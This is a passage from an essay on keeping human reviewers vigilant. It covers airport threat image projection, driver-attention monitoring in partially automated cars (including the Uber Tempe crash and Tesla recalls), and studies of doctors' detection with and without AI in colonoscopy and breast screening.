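Professionals show the effect too. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, airport agents looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-rays. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The agents detected them better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again.

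Researchers have also tested doctors at work. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast-screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Besides having a higher prevalence of cancer, the session differed from clinical work because the readers knew it was a study. An earlier laboratory study of radiologists, cited by Fleck and Mitroff, had found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy.

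A searcher who often finds targets can still miss a rare kind of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reported on a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

### Threat image projection

Airports call their planted tests threat image projection, or TIP. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works at a European airport:

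1. The system takes a stored X-ray picture of a threat and projects it onto the image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this to 1–4% of bags.
2. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button.
3. The system immediately shows whether the threat was a planted one.
4. If it was, the picture disappears and the screener checks the same bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.
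5. The system records a hit or a miss, and the airport calculates each screener's hit rate.

The hit rate is the share of planted threats that a screener catches. Under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take extra training, and many airports also require a test before the screener returns to work. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied used two libraries of about 1,000 pictures each, showing every weapon from four angles, and replaced at least a tenth of the pictures each year.

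TIP supplies the known errors that most reviewing jobs lack. Screeners at this airport saw an average of 345 planted threats in six months. At the airport's target rate of 2.9%, that is about 12,000 bags, which might well contain no real bomb.

### Do planted tests work?

Threat image projection (TIP) measures screeners' attention fairly well, whether or not it improves their attention. Buser and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 planted threats shown to 728 screeners over four years, and compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which auditors tried to smuggle real prohibited items through. Screeners caught 79% of the covert items. A TIP score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of a catch by nearly half, which would take an average screener from 79% to about 85%.

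The scores are less dependable for judging individuals. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences for a screener, meaning that at least 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Reaching that level took an average of 214 planted threats per screener. By the last six months it took 324, because most scores had bunched near the top. In that period, 82% of screeners had seen fewer than 324. If an airport had retrained its lowest scorers, it would have selected some of them because of bad luck.

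TIP data can also show when screeners' attention fades. A 2018 issue of CASRA's newsletter *Science Security* cites a checkpoint study in which the hit rate began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. The decline was 2% at first, then accelerated. The European airport in the study moved screeners to another position about every 20 minutes.

Buser and colleagues had no comparison group working without TIP, so it is harder to say whether TIP makes screeners better at finding real weapons. Hit rates rose over the four years, but the screeners may simply have become familiar with the TIP images.

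The best evidence that planted targets help comes from the laboratory, where most other remedies have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that failed, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the image they had not looked at. In the paper's first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. Mixing 50 extra displays with a T into 250 ordinary ones, and telling the students afterwards that the T was there, made them better at finding the Ts in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms.

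In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and some of them saw only one of the two letters in the planted displays. Those students got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other, which is a serious weakness of planting targets. A third experiment tracked the eyes of 32 students. Planted targets raised their hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%, but the students did not inspect more of each display before giving up. They looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often.

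If this carries over to airports, planted guns keep screeners alert to guns but do little to help them find a bomb unlike any in the library. Letters on a screen are very different from luggage, and the students practised for about an hour rather than for years. But the result fits the screening game, in which players adjusted to how often each item appeared.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies tried earlier, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that these bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan. Two readers are a high standard to beat, so planted cases might still help where an employer will pay for only one.

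### Recognisable pictures and missing false alarms

Some planted threats look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the weapon seemed to pass through another object or lay at an odd angle, or because no terrorist would have put it there. One example was a gun on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags.

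Fake-looking pictures inflate the scores only slightly. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), a follow-up with 83 screeners, estimated that removing the oddly angled weapons would raise the airport's miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. Easy hiding places inflate the scores more, since leaving out the simplest bags and trays lowered the detection rate by about ten percentage points. A terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered bag, so a 90% score doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90% of real bombs.

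The scores also leave out false alarms, so a screener who flagged every bag would get a perfect TIP score. Long queues and annoyed colleagues would soon stop that, but a screener worried about retraining could become somewhat too suspicious without anyone noticing. The system at Buser's airport counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those were rejected correctly, because they contained too much liquid or a laptop that should have been in a separate tray. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, which strengthens the temptation to memorise the planted images. None of these studies measured how often screeners game the test.

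Screeners may also come to expect every threat to be a test. Buser and colleagues warn that someone who meets threats only through TIP may wrongly assume that a bag is safe when the system indicates that it planted nothing, even though this means the suspicious object is really in the bag. They therefore recommend frequent covert tests with real objects as well.

A testing programme also doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. The United States uses TIP too and retrains screeners whose monthly scores are too low. Yet IFSEC Global reported that undercover officers got mock weapons and explosives past US checkpoints more than 70% of the time, and 95% of the time two years earlier. Those tests may have been much harder than the European airport's, so the figures are weak evidence of which country has better screeners.

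### Why airports pay for the interruptions

TIP adds work to a job that is already tiring. Suppose each planted threat adds ten seconds for the feedback and a second look. At a rate of 2.9%, that adds 0.29 seconds per bag, or about 7% to a four-second inspection. If a screener costs $40 an hour, the extra time costs about a third of a cent per bag. If a bomb on an aircraft would do $1 billion of damage, the test pays for itself if it stops one bomb in about 300 billion bags. Even if passenger delays made the test 100 times more expensive, stopping one bomb in three billion bags would be enough.

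Many countries require TIP. Without that requirement, an airport might skip the expense, since much of the loss from a missed threat would fall on passengers and airlines. As with pilots' simulator checks, the rules also apply to competitors. In the United Kingdom, QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* says the company reviews planted images for the aviation regulator and the transport department.

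Unlike the users in the incentive argument, the screeners also don't choose the equipment, so the seller has to please a manager or a public authority. The X-ray manufacturer Rapiscan advertises the monitoring as a feature. Its brochure *Threat Image Projection* describes a tool that lets supervisors compare screeners' hits and misses and set how often planted threats appear. So a company can profit from selling friction when the buyer doesn't have to put up with it. This doesn't show that sellers would keep an unpopular check voluntarily, because regulation and the separate buyer both give them reasons to keep it.

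TIP may be motivating as well as unpleasant. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that screeners otherwise get almost no feedback on how well they do their job, and that feedback usually makes work more motivating.

### Planting errors in AI output

An employer could test people who review AI output in much the same way. A system that is 99.9% accurate makes about 50 errors in 50,000 outputs, but planting errors in 3% of outputs would supply 50 known errors in about 1,700. The catch rate would apply only to errors like the planted ones, and the employer would have to remove every planted error before someone acted on it, for example by paying a false invoice.

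No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have planted errors repeatedly, with feedback, to keep reviewers of AI output alert. Researchers have instead used planted errors to measure how people respond, and a dangerous command among a coding agent's routine approval requests can serve the same purpose. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to revise a deliberately wrong score on identical student work. They randomly labelled the score as human or AI-generated and made it too harsh or too lenient. This design can show whether the AI label changes what experts correct, but not whether regular tests would make them better at correcting errors. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants received wrong AI advice on identification tasks, and those from the US military academy at West Point followed it less often than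 members of the public.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggested annotations, some of them wrong. They corrected fewer of the errors when a correction took extra effort. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers caught more targets when they could undo a mistake with a single key. An employer that plants errors should therefore make rejecting an output as easy as accepting it. Otherwise, the test will partly measure how much effort reviewers are willing to make.

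## Driver assistance: attention warnings that customers dislike

Most drivers choose the cars they supervise, whereas airport screeners use equipment that someone else bought. A carmaker could therefore lose sales if its warnings annoy people, so cars are a more direct test of the incentive argument.

With partial automation, which engineers call Level 2, the car steers within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system makes a mistake. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot, General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise. Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which handles city streets and turns but still needs the driver to watch the road. The driver might have to respond to a parked fire engine that the system hasn't recognised, or a red light it is about to run, often within a few seconds.

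### How cars check attention

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no car can tell what a driver is thinking. Carmakers instead monitor signs that are easier to measure, mainly the driver's hands and eyes, and add warnings and penalties.

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | Sensors detect small turning forces on the wheel | A driver who nudges the wheel while reading a phone |
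| Touch sensor | The wheel detects contact with a hand | Where the driver is looking |
| Camera | Software tracks the head or eyes | Daydreaming, and sometimes a covered lens |
| Escalating warnings | Lights, then sounds, then braking | A driver who responds briefly and looks away again |
| Lockout | The system stays off for the rest of the drive | Lapses too short to trigger it |

Torque sensing can also mistake an attentive driver for an inattentive one, because hands resting lightly on the wheel may not turn it enough to register. It is easy to fool. InsideEVs reported that drivers of older Teslas could jam an orange or a ball into the steering wheel to imitate a hand.

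The 2020 Tesla Model 3 that Mueller and colleagues studied had a driver-facing camera, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor attention. When the car detected no steering force, it showed a message and a flashing blue light for up to about 15 seconds. It then sounded one tone, then two. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot until the next trip.

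### What drivers learn in a month

Mueller works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation that also rates cars. Mueller's team and researchers at MIT lent a Tesla Model 3 for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation, and filmed them. The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and received 3,858 attention reminders.

Between the first week and the fourth, first-stage reminders rose by 26%, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles. Reminders that escalated past the first stage fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before a reminder escalated. Around the first-stage reminders, they spent more time with both hands off the wheel (up 33 percentage points), looking away from the road (up 9) and doing things unrelated to driving (up 9). After a reminder ended, they took their hands off the wheel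 about a second sooner than in the first week.

The warnings had some success, since long lapses became rarer. Four drivers triggered 16 lockouts, nine in the first week and one in the last. But a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so this is weak evidence that lockouts make drivers in general more attentive.

Drivers also had reason to find the reminders annoying. At the fourth week's rate, someone driving at 60 miles an hour would get one about every three minutes. Drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel in 52% of the first-stage reminders for which the researchers could see their hands. The reminders even drew drivers' eyes away from the road to the screen where they appeared. Drivers were looking at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage reminder and 56% of the time during it.

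In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) did a similar study with 29 drivers of a Volvo S90, whose Pilot Assist system also used torque sensing. They compared how much of the time people did something distracting with their hands and eyes, such as eating or using a phone, when driving with and without assistance. The three groups drove at different times, before and after software updates.

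| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours on Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second fortnight, they were distracted more than three times as often as before when using it. But the later figures come from an hour or less of driving per group, and the increase for group A was not statistically significant. It is encouraging that these drivers stayed careful for longer than laboratory volunteers, who became complacent within minutes.

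Group C used Pilot Assist much more and was distracted about a third of the time from the start. It was the only group to drive after Volvo added more urgent colours and sounds to the warnings. The researchers had also changed the training to stress the system's benefits, so the result doesn't show that stronger warnings backfire. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, Reagan said the team could not tell whether the software explained the differences between groups.

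Neither study measured a catch rate. Drivers must look at the road to catch most mistakes, but looking is not enough, as shown by the pilots who saw a faulty altimeter and failed to cross-check it.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Uber was developing a driverless car but still paid an operator to sit behind the wheel and intervene. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's sensors and cameras.

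The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in emergencies, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms, and to rely on the operator in the meantime. But the car did not alert the operator until that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before impact.

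The operator's phone was streaming a television show. During the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds at a stretch. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond in time to prevent the crash.

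This operator had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Uber had also weakened its human oversight about five months before the crash by going from two people per car to one. The second person had noted unusual events on a laptop. That job now fell to the driver, who had to look away from the road to enter notes on a tablet. The NTSB observed that the second person had also kept watch and reminded the driver to pay attention.

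Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's checks found 18 operators who had broken its ban on phones. Uber fired nine and retrained the other nine. The checks usually followed a report of a possible violation, and nobody had reported the operator in the Tempe crash, who had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

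The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor supervision as a contributing factor. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects that it makes little sense to blame the operator first, since a loss of vigilance was inevitable after so many uneventful trips. The objection is partly right, because nobody can watch an uneventful road attentively for hours, and Uber had good reason to expect lapses. But the operator chose to stream a television show, and a supervisor who looked at the video could have caught it. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reported that Uber regretted the crash and said it was committed to further prioritising safety.

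When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that sent an immediate alert to the car and a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. An employer can insist on both measures. A carmaker can't put a second person in a customer's car, but it can use a similar camera.

### Tesla's warnings and the regulator

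The NTSB had already found driver inattention and overreliance in two Autopilot crashes, in Williston, Florida, in May 2016 and in Culver City, California, in January 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six carmakers to develop better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged and to alert them when they weren't.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, opened its own Autopilot investigation in August 2021. By June 2022, the inquiry covered 830,000 cars and included 16 crashes into emergency vehicles and trucks with warning signs, according to Fortune (2022). The agency found that many drivers had done nothing to avoid a crash despite warnings from the car.

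A Twitter user suggested that drivers with more than 10,000 miles of FSD experience shouldn't be reminded to hold the wheel. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, agreed and said an update was coming, as Bishop (2023) reported in *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*. The IIHS studies suggest that experience teaches people how long they can look away, so mileage is a poor reason to drop the reminders, even though experienced drivers may know the system's weak points better than beginners.

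On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 US cars, nearly all it had sold there. Tesla conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to Teslarati, the remedy included extra checks when drivers used Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot, away from controlled-access highways. It also suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Tesla delivered the remedy as a software update and had updated 98.8% of the cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). With software updates, a carmaker can tighten or loosen the warnings on two million cars for very little money.

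NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024 after examining 956 crashes. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a role. The agency concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, while its strong steering and ease of use encouraged drivers to trust it. NHTSA called Tesla "an industry outlier" for combining a permissive system with weak monitoring, according to Storyfa's *Tesla Autopilot Was Uniquely Risky*. However, crash files can't show how often drivers fail to respond, because they omit the cases in which someone braked in time.

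The same day, the agency opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of the kinds the agency had already identified and cites concerns from crashes after the update and from the agency's own tests. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it, so that part would help least with the drivers most inclined to ignore the road.

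Later in 2024, Tesla stopped requiring FSD drivers to nudge the steering wheel as long as the cabin camera detected that they were watching the road. This made the product more comfortable and may also have improved the attention check, since a camera can detect someone who holds the wheel while reading a message.

Tesla's next change is harder to defend. At the annual meeting in November 2025, Musk said Tesla expected to let drivers text within a month or two, after reviewing the safety statistics. On 4 December, when a user asked whether the latest version of FSD allowed texting, he replied that it did, depending on the surrounding traffic. Nearly every US state bans texting at the wheel, and FSD still required supervision. The software may correctly detect that traffic is light, but it can't predict its own undetected mistakes.

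Regulators were investigating mistakes of that kind. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2.88 million cars with FSD after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights. The reports involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's report on Sina Auto. In March 2026, the agency upgraded another inquiry, which covers about 3.2 million cars. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the suspected defect: the system fails to detect that poor visibility has degraded it and to warn the driver. A driver who expects such a warning may assume that all is well when none comes, as Skitka's students did when their aid failed to announce a problem.

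On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver was reportedly using an assistance system, and NHTSA opened an investigation, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). By then, the agency had opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes that may have involved such systems. In September, a House Democrat urged it to act on drivers who sleep while using Autopilot and FSD or misuse them in other ways, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

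### The Florida verdict

Tesla usually replies that the driver is responsible. The company has said that Autopilot does not make a car autonomous and is meant for a fully attentive driver who is ready to take over, according to CBT News.

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami only partly accepted that defence in a case about a 2019 crash in Key Largo. A Model S on Autopilot had run through a junction and hit a couple standing beside a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury assigned a third of the blame to Tesla and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said the verdict was wrong and that it would appeal. It argued that the driver was solely at fault because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

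The victims in Tempe, Key Largo and Katy were all outside the car and had no say in how it monitored its driver. A verdict like this one makes the seller pay for part of their loss. Spread over the 2.03 million cars in the recall, $243 million is about $120 per car, slightly more than the $99 US price of a month of FSD. That makes one such verdict a modest deterrent, though the deterrent would be large if there were a dozen.

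### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla also argues that its technology prevents crashes. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use and one per 993,000 miles in Teslas driven without it. It put the US average at one per 702,000 miles, which makes driving on Autopilot look about nine times as safe as average US driving.

Critics object that these numbers compare different kinds of driving. People mostly use Autopilot on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Suppose that drivers crash once per 500,000 miles in town and once per two million miles on the highway, and that automation changes neither rate. Someone who splits their manual driving equally between town and highway miles will crash once per 800,000 miles. If they use automation only on highways, they will crash once per two million miles with it on, so a system with no effect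 on safety will look two and a half times as safe as manual driving.

Tesla's figures count crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint deployed, while the national figure also includes many milder ones. Teslas are also newer than the average car. Most of the ninefold difference could therefore come from something other than Autopilot, though this doesn't show that Autopilot is dangerous.

Better comparisons exist for other makes. IIHS found little evidence in insurance and police data that partial automation from BMW and Nissan prevents crashes, and it regards such systems as a convenience. But the insurance data don't show whether the system was on when a crash happened, so low-speed collisions elsewhere could have hidden a real benefit on highways.

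Even a fair comparison would measure the car and the driver together, so it couldn't show whether drivers were catching fewer of the system's errors. Driverless cars avoid this problem because their passengers don't supervise them. IIHS reported in July 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars had crash rates 68% lower than those of human drivers. If Tesla's software reached that standard without a driver's help, the attention warnings would be pointless. Until then, falling crash rates alone don't justify dropping the warnings.

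### Which motives are on record

Uber told NTSB that it removed the second operator because doing so allowed it to run more test cars, and because the tablet had made the job simple enough for one person. The motive was to save labour, not to make customers more comfortable.

Tesla's motives are less clear. Musk publicly agreed to a customer's request for fewer reminders and later promised that drivers would be able to text. That same day, shareholders approved a pay plan for him whose targets include ten million active FSD subscriptions. The plan gives him a financial interest in making FSD attractive, and letting people use their phones would presumably help. However, the claim that this interest led Tesla to relax the warnings is an inference.

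There are innocent explanations too. Musk may believe the software has become good enough to need less supervision. Many of the old reminders went to people whose hands were already on the wheel, so it was sensible to remove some. Strict monitoring can also backfire if drivers turn the system off to send a text and steer with a knee, which is probably more dangerous than texting with FSD on. But this last argument would justify loosening any rule people are willing to break. Tesla could test it by publishing how often drivers switch off FSD and then pick up a phone.

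### Carmakers that monitor more strictly

In March 2024, IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 systems from nine carmakers. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The tests in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) included covering the camera, looking down and holding a phone-sized foam block. To earn a good rating, a system had to give two kinds of warning within 10 seconds and start slowing the car within 35 seconds if the driver did not respond.

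Lexus Teammate, the best of the 14 systems, began its warnings after four seconds and its emergency slowdown after 16. Only GM's Super Cruise met every emergency requirement. It slowed the car, called for help and locked the driver out. Ford's systems came very close to meeting all the monitoring requirements but were rated poor overall because IIHS also scored other features, such as whether the system worked with seat belts unfastened. Both Tesla systems were rated poor, but IIHS tested software from before the recall and found FSD's attention reminders nearly as good as the leaders'. Tesla does differ from its stricter competitors, but the contrast is less clear-cut than NHTSA's description of it as an "outlier" suggests.

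Buyers don't seem to have strongly rejected strict monitoring. GM has sold Super Cruise, which monitors the driver's eyes, since 2017 and has extended it to many more models. It probably wouldn't have done so if the feature drove customers away. Sales figures can't isolate the effect of the monitoring, though, because people also choose a car for its price, size and range.

Drivers may not mind the warnings as much as carmakers fear. Mueller and colleagues report that many regular users find attention reminders only mildly annoying, but lockouts much worse. In a survey reported by CBT News, about 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had locked them out at some point, and they were still using it. Drivers may accept GM's camera because they can take their hands off the wheel if they keep their eyes on the road.

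Buyers don't seem to reward strict attention warnings much either, and they can't easily find out which cars have them. The Tesla Model Y won IIHS's Top Safety Pick+ award in September 2026. IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) describes requirements that include crash tests, headlights and pedestrian detection, so a shopper who relied on the award would learn little about how well a car keeps its driver attentive.

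Cooperative steering is a promising design that needs no extra warnings. It lets drivers make small corrections within the lane while the system stays on. Of the 14 systems, only Super Cruise and the two Tesla systems switched off lane centring in 2024 when the driver steered at all, which IIHS warned can discourage drivers from physically taking part in the driving. IIHS surveyed 1,260 owners of partially automated cars and reported in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* that those whose cars allowed shared steering were 40–48% less likely to say they would stay hands-free when the traffic or road became stressful. The survey recorded what owners said they would do, and people who chose different cars may already have differed as drivers, so the finding still needs to be checked by filming drivers on the road.

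## Colonoscopy and breast screening: doctors working with and without AI

The driving studies recorded where people looked but not how many of the car's mistakes they caught. Medical researchers can get closer to measuring this, because laboratories examine the tissue doctors remove and missed cancers are usually discovered later. They have compared how doctors perform with AI, without it, and with AI that is wrong.

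In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for polyps, small growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. Detection software analyses the camera's video and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor has to dismiss the false boxes and find the polyps the software misses. In breast screening, the software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and a radiologist decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

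### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Romańczyk (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced detection software in late 2021. After the introduction, whether a doctor used the software depended on the date of the examination. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience, according to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

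The main outcome was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards. The rate doesn't measure the share of adenomas that doctors find, because nobody knows how many they missed. A colonoscopy in which the doctor finds one adenoma and overlooks three still counts towards the rate. A change in the rate is evidence about the doctors only if the patients stayed much the same.

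Before the doctors began using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). After they began using it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without AI (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies, so the doctors seem to have missed more of the less dangerous ones. In a comment quoted by Healthcare in Europe, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

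A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed at the same time. Women made up 62% of patients before and 55% after, and doctors in this study found adenomas more often in men, so the change in patients should have raised detection slightly. Instead, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27% in the raw figures and by 31% after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

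Other differences could have gone unrecorded. Zhou notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether the patients examined without AI in the second period were chosen at random. If doctors sometimes used AI for patients who seemed likely to have polyps, the patients examined without it would have had fewer polyps to find. The paper also doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, and doctors find fewer polyps when they hurry.

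Workload is another possible explanation. In remarks published by the Science Media Centre, Venet Osmani pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 after, including those done with AI. If the same 19 doctors did them all, each went from about 14 a month to about 24. That doesn't sound exhausting, though the doctors may have had many other patients.

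### Lost skill or less attention

Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. Of the 1,382 later colonoscopies, 734 used AI, or about 39 per doctor. So few procedures seem unlikely to have erased what these doctors had learned from thousands. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's box to appear, and searched less actively when they worked without it.

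Zhou describes an earlier eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, which found that people's eyes travelled less far across the screen when the software was on. In a letter replying to the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite research on automation bias and how hard it can be to verify a machine's output. A patient whose doctor has no AI that day is equally badly off whether the doctor has stopped searching or has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like, but the remedies differ. A doctor who has stopped searching may start again after a reminder or a few weeks without the software, while one who has forgotten needs practice.

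A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 suggests that any loss is temporary. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

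| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. For the experienced doctors, the result is compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. This is evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one.

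Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were switching back and forth. Another, simpler reason may be that the Norwegian measure leaves out polyps under 5 mm. If doctors who are used to AI overlook mainly the smallest growths, only the Polish study would detect the loss. The less experienced doctors could also have improved with practice over the roughly two years between their first and last colonoscopies in the trial, which would have hidden a loss.

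Okumura and colleagues in Japan also found no decline in unaided detection over three years, and the doctors with the highest detection rates kept improving. But *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese results, pointed out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the group without AI. The letter suggests that the software draws attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. However, the comparison rests on 31 cancers in one group and 16 in the other, and the patients in the two groups may have differed because the study was not a randomised trial.

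The evidence for a short-term drop in detection without AI therefore comes from one study, with a plausible mechanism, and nobody has yet shown a lasting drop in colonoscopy.

### When the AI is wrong

Besides performing well without the software, doctors have to catch its errors when they use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known test of this, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

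| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column approximates how often readers caught errors. That rate more than doubled with experience, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of these mammograms. The two columns cover different mammograms, so some of the gap may reflect how hard the cases were. The study also used no real AI, no patients were waiting for results, and the error rate in the main set was 30%, far above that of products in use.

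Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested a commercial AI system with ten readers from England's National Health Service (NHS), who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and again with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong, including 14 cancers it had failed to mark. The readers detected 71% of those cancers on their own and 39% with the AI. They also moved their gaze to new points slightly less often with the AI, perhaps because they took the absence of a mark to mean there was less to look for.

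False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 21% on their own and 39% with the AI. They were evidently willing to overrule a mark they could inspect. When the AI fails to mark something, readers can only catch the error by searching the whole image again. Pilots and students in flight simulators had the same difficulty with faults that a computer failed to report.

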